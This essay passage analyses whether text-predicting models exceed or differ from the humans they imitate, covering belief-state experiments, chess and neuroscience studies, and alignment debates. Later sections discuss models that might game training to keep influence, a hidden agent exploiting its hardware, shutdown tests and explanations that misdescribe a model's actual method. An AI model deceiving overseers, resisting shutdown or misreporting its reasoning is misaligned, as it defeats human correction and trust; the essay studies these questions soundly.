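For example, the first 1 could be the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, because a random digit is 1 only half the time. In general, write the belief as a row of probabilities η, and let T(x) be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the chance that a source in state i writes x and moves to state j. After the symbol x, the new belief is

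η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

The source has three states, but a predictor can hold seven different beliefs about it. Three of the beliefs in the table make the two digits equally likely to come next, but lead to different expectations about later digits. A predictor that kept only the odds for the next digit would soon make worse predictions.

In this example the predictor becomes certain after two or three digits. With other sources it never does, because each symbol could have come from several states. Shai and colleagues studied one such source, called Mess3, which has three hidden states and an alphabet of three letters. The beliefs a predictor can hold about its state form a fractal, a pattern with ever finer detail. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, only to predict the next letter. They looked for the beliefs in the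 64 numbers that the network holds at its last layer. A two-dimensional slice of these numbers closely reproduced the fractal, which had emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed towards the centre, so their method had not created it.

They also tried a source with 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. They measured fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match. The distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between full beliefs with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol odds. So the network had kept information about the more distant future, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol.

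Sources like Mess3 are common. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) write in *Divergent Predictive States* that the best predictive models of sources with finitely many hidden states generically need infinitely many states. A machine with three states may therefore produce a text that takes infinitely many states to predict as well as possible.

A predictor needs infinitely many beliefs about Mess3 only if it must be exactly right, and it can round them instead. Each belief is just three probabilities that add up to one, and updating it takes some multiplication and a division. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017) puts bounds on how prediction improves as a predictor distinguishes beliefs more finely. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) compares the memory needed to predict and to produce the output of simple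 sources of two symbols. The difference is largest when successive symbols are almost independent, but the past hardly helps in that case, so a predictor that ignored it would lose almost no accuracy.

The mathematics supports Yudkowsky's general principle, and the experiments show that networks do at least some of the extra work. In these cases, the extra work is keeping track of the state of a source with short, simple rules. This falls far short of showing that a predictor of alignment papers must be a better researcher than the people who wrote them.

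### Kulveit's objection

Near the end of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs are being trained on a harder task than being an actual human. He infers that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as people do. In the comments, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that predicting internet text has no ceiling at human intelligence, but he thought the comparison with being human was wrong.

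Kulveit pointed out that human brains also learn partly by predicting their next sensory inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the theory behind this, predictive coding, as a very close though inexact analogue of next-token prediction. Kulveit argued that, without limits on time and computing, predicting one's senses is about as general and difficult as predicting the internet. His example was a friend who had worked on the data that led to the detection of the Higgs boson, which took a human brain with a good model of enormous numbers of particle collisions. If Yudkowsky judges the model's task at its hardest, he should judge the human task the same way.

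Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being an actual human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. Kulveit didn't see how this showed which was harder, since GPT-4 predicts text better than a person but can't do what a person does all day. Similarly, he said, a phone can store a 50,000-digit number that its owner can't remember, but this implies very little about which is more intelligent. He thought the useful differences between GPT and humans were in the data, the architecture and the limits on computing, and that these could lead a model to think like a person or very differently.

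Another commenter objected that training modifies a GPT whenever it predicts badly, while nobody performs brain surgery on a person for making a mistake. Kulveit replied that brains also change a little after such errors. He then offered the commenter a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a major unsolved problem in computer science. He doubted that the offer had made anyone smarter, even though the task was hard and the reward high. The commenter replied that he had spent the five minutes sitting in a quiet room, predicting his sensory input pretty well.

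The reply identifies a real difference between people and models. People can ignore most hard predictions, while a model in training is penalized for errors on every token in the dataset, including the factors of large numbers. But Kulveit is right that a penalty for failing doesn't by itself teach anyone how to succeed.

The argument resumed when LessWrong members later reviewed the best posts of 2023. One reviewer complained that the essay had reached a correct conclusion by invalid reasoning and that readers had been too impressed by its author to care. A defender answered that Yudkowsky meant that even after a model predicts as well as a person, training would still adjust it towards greater ability, and that he had never been comparing two tasks in the abstract. A second defender took the disputed sentence to mean that the task is harder than doing it as well as a human does, and added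 that this is true of practically all tasks, including playing chess and calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that the second defender's reading was the one he intended.

Understood this way, the claim follows from the loss formula, and Kulveit said he had never disputed the broad argument. It is also a much smaller claim. Chess has no ceiling at human ability either, but that doesn't mean a program trained to play it must think in an inhuman way. Another reviewer accused Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey, meaning that he made a bold claim and retreated to a modest one when challenged. His title and last line are about what GPTs are, while most of his examples are about what their training rewards. Yudkowsky tries to connect the two in his passages about an actress and a flint handaxe, but the connection doesn't follow from the loss formula.

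### An incentive is not yet an ability

Kulveit argued, more practically, that we can tell very little from a loss function about what a system will actually learn. He noted that some people would love to predict winning lottery numbers but can't.

Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explained what would probably happen with hashes. Suppose each character of a hash is equally likely to be any of 64 characters. A model could use the writer's method of choosing a likely sentence and computing its hash, then predict that hash with high confidence. It would nearly always be wrong, and its loss would be very high. It does much better by giving each possible character a probability of 1/64, for a loss of 6 bits per character. Sampling from the trained model then produces a random string followed by an unrelated sentence. The model has learned neither to break the hash nor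 to imitate the person, who could easily have produced a matching pair.

Training couldn't easily overcome this, because it improves a model through small adjustments. A model that learns a few rules about divisibility makes slightly better guesses about the factors of 8633, and training can build on that improvement. But knowing half the steps of SHA-256 gives practically no help in reversing it, so training has no series of small improvements to build on, even though the formula rewards the complete ability.

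A participant in a parallel discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the situation to a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that picks moves at random still wins a third of the time. We can therefore infer little about a program with an ordinary score from the difficulty of a perfect one. In the same discussion, Christiano expected models to become much smarter than people in the limit, but he expected AI to transform the world well before anyone reached that limit.

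Short of that limit, a model has to use its limited capacity where it lowers the loss most. Kulveit divided a person's mistakes into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to run the same process that led to it. Predicting the random ones would waste capacity even if it were possible.

Suppose a researcher's best idea takes up 200 tokens in a training set of ten trillion, and that understanding it would reduce the loss on each of those tokens by 3. The average loss would fall by 600 divided by ten trillion, or 0.00000000006. Training would barely favour that understanding unless the same skill also helped predict a lot of other text. General reasoning probably does help, but the ability to see why an alignment method will fail might not, since so few authors have shown it.

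Being good at prediction doesn't automatically make a model good at writing long texts, either. One commenter set out an argument from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. During pretraining the model always continues text from the dataset, but during sampling it continues its own text, including any mistakes. If each token had a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins the rest, the chance of writing a 2,000-token argument without such an error would be 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. Halving the error rate would only double the length the model could write with the same chance of success. The weak point is the assumption that mistakes are permanent. Other commenters replied that they already got better answers by having the model check its own work, though one found that it couldn't recognise its illegal chess moves.

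### Text that no person wrote

*Implications of Predicting the Next Token*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, covers much of the same material. It describes prediction problems that range from continuing a teenager's forum post that repeats one word to reversing a SHA-256 hash. It also stresses that training demands much more than understanding. A model may predict exactly what happens next in a scene and still score poorly if it can't predict which word the author will choose. Information about the author's keyboard layout helps in predicting a typo.

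The post differs in emphasis from the 2023 essay on who or what writes the text. People write most of the text on the internet, but programs produce some of it, and models are fairly good at continuing that too. The post therefore leans towards the view that a model learns about whatever processes in the world lead to text, with human authors as one kind among several. Language models produce a growing share of the text that people don't write. If developers condition a predictor on the title page of an alignment paper dated some years ahead, it might reasonably predict that an AI wrote the paper, and the character would then not be a human researcher.

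A model that has to predict a similar model's output can use a shortcut, because much of what it would have to work out about the author is also true of itself. The post concludes that training on model-written text rewards models for recognising it and for having some model of themselves. The predictor and the author don't match exactly, since the text comes from earlier models and the new one never sees its own output during pretraining.

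This is another argument about incentives and should be read with the same caution as the hash example. The post cites experiments as evidence that models can introspect. In them, researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity, and the model named it more often than chance. That makes the shortcut possible, but it doesn't show that models learned to introspect by predicting one another's text, or that they use the ability when they predict a person's.

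## Where models trained on human output have outdone humans

The argument from the prediction loss is about what training rewards, but experiments can show what models have learned from human output. In several experiments the models did better than people, which can mean three different things. A model may predict human text more accurately than people can. It may do a task, such as playing chess, better than any one of the demonstrators, the people whose examples it learned from. Or it may do something the demonstrators couldn't have done even by pooling everything they knew. The evidence is good for prediction, good under certain conditions for beating single demonstrators, and close to absent for beating the whole group.

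### Guessing the next token of web text

A 2020 talk claimed that people were better than GPT-3 at predicting text, with a perplexity of about 12 against GPT-3's 20.5. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A predictor with a perplexity of 12 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced the human figure to a study that had people judge how human various sentences looked, then extrapolated a curve far beyond its data. They rejected the figure and measured human performance directly.

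Sixty players read random passages of web text one token at a time, guessing each token before seeing it. Across 18,530 guesses, their average accuracy was 29%, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help, since seven players who each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from unfamiliar tokens such as word fragments, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

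Language models are trained to assign accurate probabilities to the next token, not just to guess the most likely one, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second game to test people on this. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, the 54 players saw only two candidates, the true next token and one written by a small version of GPT-2, and estimated how likely each was to be the true one. People again did worse than small language models. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 120 prompts and the scoring penalises players who are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage.

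Developers had trained these models only to predict text, so no other training can explain the result. The result supports Yudkowsky's claim that prediction training doesn't stop at human ability. It gives much less support to the idea that such a predictor must be cleverer than people overall, because GPT-2 wrote worse than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues note that a writer needs to come up with only one reasonable continuation.

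Memory probably accounts for much of the advantage. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models can store more general knowledge than people, and that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews research that uses language models to explain how people read. As the models got better at predicting words, they got worse at explaining human reading. Oh and Linzen think this is because current models predict words far better than readers do, thanks to more training text and a stronger memory for both that text and what came earlier on the page. None of these advantages is superior reasoning, but they suggest that a model's predictions can become less like a person's as they improve.

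### Telling real results from altered ones

Much web text can be predicted only by someone who knows a lot of trivia. It is harder to predict the results section of a scientific paper, an example Yudkowsky used in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each, keeping the background and methods but changing the outcome, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". The task was to pick the real abstract, so guessing would be right half the time.

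The researchers computed each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with lower perplexity as its choice, instead of asking it for an answer, so this directly tested the quantity that pretraining reduces. The models averaged 81.4% on 200 pairs, while the 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty, averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on each item raised the human score to 66.2%.

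Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. A small model that they trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test items, also beat the experts. The models did much worse when given only the sentences with the altered results, so they were also using the background and methods. Versions tuned for conversation did worse than the plain predictors they came from.

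The models and the experts also found different items hard. The correlation in item difficulty averaged only 0.15 between a model and the experts, against 0.75 between two models. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), trained models on scientific text with the order reversed, and these also excelled at the test. The skill therefore doesn't seem to depend on following an argument in the order a person would read it.

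Models have done less well in later tests. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models which of two ideas from AI papers had worked better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance when used off the shelf. The researchers took this to show that much depends on drawing the ability out properly. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences with 14% to 26% accuracy, compared with about 20% for human experts. These scores aren't comparable with the 81.4% in neuroscience, where the model only had to choose between two written abstracts.

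The experts in *SciPredict* were clearly better than the models at knowing when they could make a prediction. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models stayed near 20% however confident they were. In the neuroscience study, though, models chose correctly more often when the difference in perplexity was larger. Researchers would need judgement like the experts' to decide which experiment to run.

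The neuroscience result is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's point that predicting scientific text can require knowledge of the world that a human specialist lacks. But it concerns only prediction, and the comparison was with individual neuroscientists. A model trained on the field's papers may beat each neuroscientist by combining what the papers say, without knowing anything new to the field.

### Outplaying every player in the data

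Choosing good chess moves is a better analogy for research than guessing somebody's next word. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* that a model trained solely to imitate weak players can play much better than any of them, though only in some conditions.

The researchers made three training sets from about a billion games on the website Lichess, limited to players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 or up to 1500. They trained a small transformer on each set to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models were given no board, rules or reward for winning. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength. At the right setting, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A player rated 450 points above an opponent would normally expect to take more than 90% of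 the available points in a match. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The setting that mattered was temperature, which controls how a program draws from the model's probabilities. In the usual form, a temperature τ changes each probability p to

p^(1/τ) / (sum of p^(1/τ) over all the options)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If a model gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and a temperature of 0.1 raises the first above 0.99. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always plays the most probable move.

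This turns imitation into a vote. Suppose a position has one good move and one blunder, and that three players each find the good move 70% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least two of them find it is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Suppose the training data contain one game by each player from this position. The model lowers its loss by giving each move a probability equal to the share of players who chose it, so if two of the three found the good move, that move gets a probability of 2/3. At a temperature of 1, the model in effect picks one of the three players at random and copies that player's move, so it is right 70% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it plays the move that most of them chose and is right 78.4% of the time. It improves without any new idea about chess, because it stops reproducing mistakes that most of the players didn't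 make.

The example depends on the players making their mistakes independently. If all three instead made the same mistake in a fifth of positions and were right 87.5% of the time, independently, in the rest, each would still be right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7). But the majority would be wrong in that fifth of positions, however many such players voted.

| Players voting | All errors independent | Same error in a fifth of positions | All errors shared |
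|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% | 70% |
| As many as you like | 100% | 80% | 70% |

A majority vote can also make play worse. If 60% of players take a pawn that loses the game, a model trained on their games avoids it 40% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1, but takes it almost every time at a temperature near zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the example in any situation, a perfect imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 performs at the demonstrators' average, so it can't beat the best of them. Sampled at a lower temperature, it can beat the best demonstrator if the most probable choices are better on average than that demonstrator's.

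In the chess games, the improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at an important moment, and that different players blunder in different positions.

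Shared errors may also explain why the model trained on players up to 1500 didn't improve on them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player isn't a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. If so, the stronger players would have more of their errors in common. The researchers measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up often, and found the least variety in the set that went up to 1500. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because most positions after about move 16 occurred only once and couldn't be measured.

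The chess result confirms a claim Yudkowsky was defending in 2023, that a system trained on human output can be more capable than everyone who produced it. At least in chess, it also counts against the part of Lethality 32 that expects pure imitation to stay weak. But the model could outplay the humans by removing their errors, without being a superior mind that figures them out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

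### Demonstrators who know different things

A vote treats everyone as equally informed about everything, but real authors mostly write about what they know, which gives an imitator another way to beat them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the chess work to small artificial worlds where they controlled who knew what. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it and held false beliefs about the rest, and fine-tuned language models on paragraphs the experts "wrote".

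In the first experiment, the experts' errors were random. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. About 20 experts were right about any given fact. They were not a majority, but they usually formed the largest group because the other experts' wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities.

Next, they gave each expert a speciality. Imagine a lawyer who is right about 90% of legal questions and 10% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer with the opposite scores. On a test with equal numbers of both, each gets 50%. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model that imitates the mixture also gets 50%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, without any change in temperature. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues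 prove that a model can beat both in this way only if

average of [(a's score − b's score) × (a's share of the text − b's share of the text)] > 0

where the average runs over the test questions. In words, the better-informed expert has to be the one who writes more. In the experiments, models became almost perfect with enough specialists, even when each specialist knew just 1% of the facts.

The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know who wrote a novel, and another might know where that author was born, but neither could say where the novel's author was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on both kinds of fact, plus 80,000 examples of two-step facts in which a single expert knew both halves. On questions that required combining facts from two experts, the model scored 34%, while simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most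 common answer of the right type, scored 20%. Adding varied phrasings of the basic facts raised the model's score to 37%. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised its score above 60%.

So the model could combine facts that nobody in its data had combined, though not very reliably. It could recall nearly all the single facts but missed about two thirds of the combinations when it had to answer immediately. This is fairly encouraging for a plan to imitate researchers. A model trained on a whole field's papers could connect a result in one speciality with a problem in another, which a single researcher might never do. It is also evidence against a simple reading of Yudkowsky's claim about words, since the model sometimes found answers that no single author had. But the experts could have answered the same questions by talking to each other. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework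 leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model would acquire an ability that no combination of its sources provides.

### Beyond what the demonstrators know together

To test whether a model can discover something new, researchers need to be sure that the people it learned from didn't already know it. One way is to train the model only on old text. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model whose training data end in 1930, and proposes testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. It also cites a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

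A success would need careful interpretation, because a modern preface in a scanned book could give away the answer. To look for such leaks, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) gives models with different cutoff dates short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and measures how surprising each description is to each model. Surprise starts to rise around a model's cutoff date and is higher afterwards, as one would expect if little later text had leaked in. It also means these models did not predict later events well, although Yudkowsky is right that the loss would reward a model for predicting the news. They are much smaller than today's leading models, so the result is weak evidence about what a larger one could do.

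The training method also matters. One project has trained a model on physics texts from before 1900, but its model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, describes this as an intermediate stage before further training that ends in "discovery RL", a form of reinforcement learning. If the finished model rediscovered a piece of twentieth-century physics, that might be due to the reinforcement learning rather than the training on human texts.

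Even if one of these projects clearly succeeded, people could still dispute what the demonstrators jointly knew. General relativity uses geometry that Bernhard Riemann introduced in the 1850s, so Einstein was partly combining other people's work. A model that did the same might only be answering a much harder version of the question about the novelist's birthplace. For now, these projects neither support nor refute the claim that faithfully imitating people yields no insight beyond theirs.

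Scores from the leading models of 2026 can't show how far imitation alone goes either, because developers also train these models on outcomes. If one of them solves a problem that no person has solved, we can't tell from the score how much of the ability came from human text and how much from trial and error. In chess, the two methods gave very different results. AlphaZero, which learned by reinforcement from games against itself, far surpassed the Stockfish of its day, while models that only imitated players rated up to 1500 stayed at about that level. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question of what pure text prediction can achieve "academic in 2024". That is reasonable for someone forecasting what AI will be able to do, but less so for someone who wants to rely on AI researchers because they imitate people, and who therefore needs to know what imitation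 can achieve without training on outcomes.

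## Why the predictor is not the person it predicts

The case for trusting an imitated researcher depends on that researcher having humane motives. But developers train and run a predictor of the researcher, and Yudkowsky argues that a predictor need not be much like the people it predicts.

### The actress and the handaxe

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky points out that people make errors when they talk, and that developers train a GPT to predict those errors. He imagines an outside mind that knows you well enough to foresee your errors. If this mind became an actress and played you, she would reproduce your errors, but that wouldn't make her as error-prone as you are.

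Suppose a researcher called Ann writes a plus sign instead of a minus sign 30% of the time at one step of a derivation. A good predictor given her notes assigns the plus sign a probability of 0.3, so a program that samples from it makes the mistake as often as she does. If the same derivation appears in a carefully edited textbook, the predictor assigns nearly all the probability to the minus sign. Even in Ann's notes, sampling at a low temperature, as in the chess experiments, would remove the mistake. Developers who judged the predictor by its imitation of Ann's algebra would therefore underestimate its ability.

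Yudkowsky's actress differs from her character in ability. He doesn't discuss her motives, but the reasoning extends to them fairly easily. Suppose Ann finds a flaw in her own method, and the predictor assigns a probability of 0.95 to her reporting it. The sampled Ann will then usually be honest. If the developers gave the same network a swindler's letters, it would continue the swindle. In both cases the output reflects what the model has learned about the writer.

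One way to write down what an ideal predictor computes is

p(next token | text) = Σ p(author | text) × p(next token | author, text)

where the sum runs over everyone who might have written the text. The first factor is about who is writing, and the second is about what that person would write next. This suggests a picture of the network as a large, general ability to be anybody, plus a small part that works out whom to be.

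Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a predictor has a difficult ability to be like anyone and then easily figures out whom to be. He points out that people don't predict how a flint handaxe will chip that way. He also guesses that identifying a speaker well enough to expect "mongo", the invented word in his earlier example, is harder mental work than saying it. If so, most of the predictor's intelligence would go into inferring things about the author, and the part that does this needn't resemble the author at all.

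Yudkowsky had made a similar claim in 2022, at the end of Lethality 32, where he wrote that a system powerful enough to figure people out no longer really works as imitative human thought. He goes further in Lethality 33. The numbers inside a network are hard to read, but he thinks their content is also very likely so alien that it wouldn't translate well into human thinking even if people could read it.

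The handaxe is a rather favourable example for him because flint doesn't think, so someone can predict a stone without anything in their head resembling it. But to predict the last line of a calculation, a predictor has to get the result, and an obvious way to do that is to calculate. Kulveit similarly argues that the simplest way to predict systematic mistakes is often to run the process that leads to them. The analogy is therefore weakest for an author's reasoning, which is what a plan to imitate researchers needs most.

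### What the difference implies about aims

After the first page of a decent researcher's paper, a good text predictor will assign a high probability to decent behaviour, whether the predictor itself has good aims, bad aims or no aims. Seeing that behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the predictor's aims.

The difference between a predictor and the person it predicts doesn't give any reason to believe that the predictor has goals. A weather model, for example, predicts hurricanes without having any. Someone who fears the predictor needs a separate argument that training would give it goals of its own.

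Christiano thinks, as one of his agreements in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that above some level of capability, AIs with a very wide range of motivations would minimize their loss in training because doing so helps them keep their influence over the world. Such a predictor would predict kind people accurately for reasons unrelated to kindness.

In his next agreement, number 16, Christiano concedes that training an AI on his attempts to be nice would be more likely to teach it the physical process behind them than a habit of niceness. One reason is that real data are imperfect. If 20 of 1,000 replies were curt because he was tired, a model with a habit of niceness might give each curt reply a probability of 0.01, while a model of Christiano that includes his tiredness might give it 0.5. If the two do equally well on the other 980 replies, the model of Christiano has a lower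 total loss by 20 × ln(0.5 / 0.01), or about 78, so training favours it.

A model of the whole process that produces the dataset and a model with a habit of niceness both write nice replies as long as the process stays the same. If someone started altering the replies before they reached the dataset, the first model would learn to predict the alterations, while the second would resist learning them. Christiano adds in a footnote that an AI with a good model of people will tend to use it to predict their judgements, and so will copy their errors in new situations even if the training examples contained no errors. For imitated researchers, the worrying situations are those no researcher has faced, such as checking the safety of a system far more capable than people.

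A commenter on Christiano's list agreed with the general point but wanted to know more about the AI and its training before judging which of the two it would learn, and expected to remain quite uncertain even then. The example of the curt replies leaves room for that doubt because it depends on a detailed model of Christiano being easy to learn. A network with limited capacity might keep the simpler habit even though its loss would be higher. Even a very detailed model of Christiano doesn't need aims of its own. Agreement 16 undermines the inference that a system trained on nice data will be nice, but it doesn't show that the system is hostile.

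Yudkowsky's main example of training that produces unintended goals is human evolution. Christiano considers animal breeding a better analogy because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks that if humans had been bred for friendliness, they would quite likely be friendly throughout the current range of human behaviour. He finds it plausible that their friendliness would fail only at abilities far beyond those of current humans. In that case, imitations of researchers could be trustworthy even if a superintelligence might not be.

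### Laws of physics and captive aliens

In the last line of his 2023 essay, Yudkowsky denies that GPTs are either imitators or simulators. Some alignment researchers had by then adopted the simulator view, which compares a trained predictor to the laws of physics and its characters to the things those laws govern. The same physics governs a doctor who wants to cure people and a poisoner who doesn't. Likewise, a predictor can write a scene in which two characters want opposite things, and both characters disappear when the scene ends.

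*The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), describes a version of this called the operating system view. The paper credits the broader idea that models simulate characters to several earlier writers, including one who posts as janus. In the operating system view, the network doesn't use its characters as puppets, just as physics doesn't use people as puppets.

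Supporters of this view agree with Yudkowsky that the predictor and the person are different, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion about safety. If only the characters have aims, a developer who knows which character is running and what it wants knows all the aims that matter. An AI imitating a researcher could then be about as trustworthy as the character it plays.

The reviewer who called the essay a motte-and-bailey, for moving from what training rewards to what GPTs are, also asked why it mattered that the training task is harder than being human. If the conclusion is that models think differently from people, the argument should depend on whether the task is different, not on whether it is harder. Even a different task would not by itself show that models think differently, because prediction loss determines which outputs score well but not how the network arrives at them. In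 an exam, one student may get the right answers by understanding the subject and another by memorising old papers. The same criticism applies equally to inferring from the loss alone that a GPT is a simulator.

Zack Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023) presents the dispute as a dialogue between Doomimir, a pessimist, and Simplicia, an optimist. Doomimir imagines that people capture an alien and force her to act in a play. She learns her lines in English, but her performance gives little assurance about what she would do if she became much more intelligent. Unlike the actress in Yudkowsky's essay, she has different goals from her character. Simplicia replies that the alien was an animal with goals and drives before she started acting, that she learned her lines to avoid punishment, and that nothing like this seems to be happening in a network that fits a curve to data.

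A commenter on the dialogue thought Simplicia had conceded too much. The actress metaphor assumes a little agent inside the model with goals of its own, and the commenter saw no evidence of one. The models had become much more intelligent from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but they had not become more like an agent forced to predict text. The commenter added that GPTs don't steer a text to make it easier to predict. In pretraining, the rest of the document is already fixed, so steering can't reduce the loss.

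Others weren't convinced. One worried that a model with a hidden agent inside could score better than one without, for example by exploiting the computer it runs on to find the text it is supposed to predict. Another gave the example of a prompt that contains the hash of a password and asks for the password. A person could search for it by brute force or pay the author $5 to reveal it. This commenter argued that a model that never finds such strategies won't reach human level, because ordinary human intelligence includes some pursuit of goals. The first commenter answered that a language model can't take such steps because it has to produce its next token immediately. The other agreed, and concluded that a system able to do what people do would need to be more of an agent than a language model alone.

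An imitated researcher would need to run experiments, look things up and carry out long plans. Developers can make this possible by connecting the model to tools and letting it work for days. The system would then pursue goals, so evidence that a predictor alone doesn't pursue them would be less reassuring. However, those goals could still belong to the imitated researcher rather than the predictor.

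The commenters also argued about whether a character's words show what a system would do. In Davis's dialogue, a user tells GPT-4 that it needs to be shut down so that its goals can be adjusted, and the AI character agrees. One commenter objected that nobody had tried to shut anything down. The character had only produced a sentence about shutdown, which might have no connection with a system's actions. As a better test, the commenter suggested pausing a system that uses a language model to make and carry out plans, and inserting the observation that the user is trying to turn it off. The commenter would count it as real evidence if the system then planned to allow the shutdown and carried out that plan. The commenter expected such systems to pass, but also to be too weak to matter much. Another commenter proposed giving ChatGPT a function described as permanently deleting the model, then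 telling it to shut itself down.

The same distinction applies to an imitated researcher who promises to report any flaw in an alignment method. To test the promise, developers could plant a flaw in the researcher's data and see whether the report mentions it. The result would be better evidence than the promise, although Doomimir could still say that a clever enough actress would recognise the test.

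### How a model adds and how it explains adding

Looking inside a model may show how it makes its predictions. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 without writing out any working. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, write the 5 and carry the 1.

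A model that learns from text could easily explain addition one way and do it another. Many people have written explanations of carrying, so it learns to predict those explanations. It also has to predict sums that appear without any working, and it can learn whatever method gets them right. The explanation it gives is what the character it is predicting would say, and may not describe the method the predictor uses.

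This finding supports Yudkowsky's distinction fairly directly. If an imitated researcher says that a method is safe because of a certain theorem, the theorem may have played no part in how the system reached its verdict. People can check the theorem, but they would be unwise to treat the explanation as a record of the system's reasoning. Human explanations have the same weakness to some degree. The finding covers only addition done in one step. When a model writes out a long calculation, later steps can use what it has written, so the text may help produce the answer.

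The finding is less favourable to item 33. The model's method was unusual but not "utterly alien", since the researchers could explain it in ordinary terms and a person could use it. The method is not evidence about the model's aims.

Davis's follow-up dialogue, *The Standard Analogy*, has other evidence of this kind. Simplicia points out that when researchers train image classifiers to resist images designed to fool them, the images that still fool the classifiers also affect human perception. Generative models used as classifiers tend to identify objects by shape, as people do, and handle unfamiliar images similarly. She asks why progress in making machines behave like people shouldn't count as progress on alignment. Elsewhere in the dialogue, she says experience contradicts Doomimir's conviction that developers can't get what they train for.

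These examples weaken the assumption that a network must represent the world in a completely foreign way. They have less to do with motives, because two people can recognise the same cat and want to do different things with it. Christiano also separates the two questions. He thinks it quite possible that AIs will build most of their scientific knowledge through reasoning and inquiry that people would recognise, even if their minds are quite different from ours. An AI trained to imitate researchers might then do science in a familiar way without sharing their motives.

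### Training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues ask how far a character governs what an AI does. They distinguish the network from the Assistant, the character whose replies it produces in a conversation. According to their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training mainly selects and refines one of them. On this view, the Assistant's traits explain much of how the whole system behaves.

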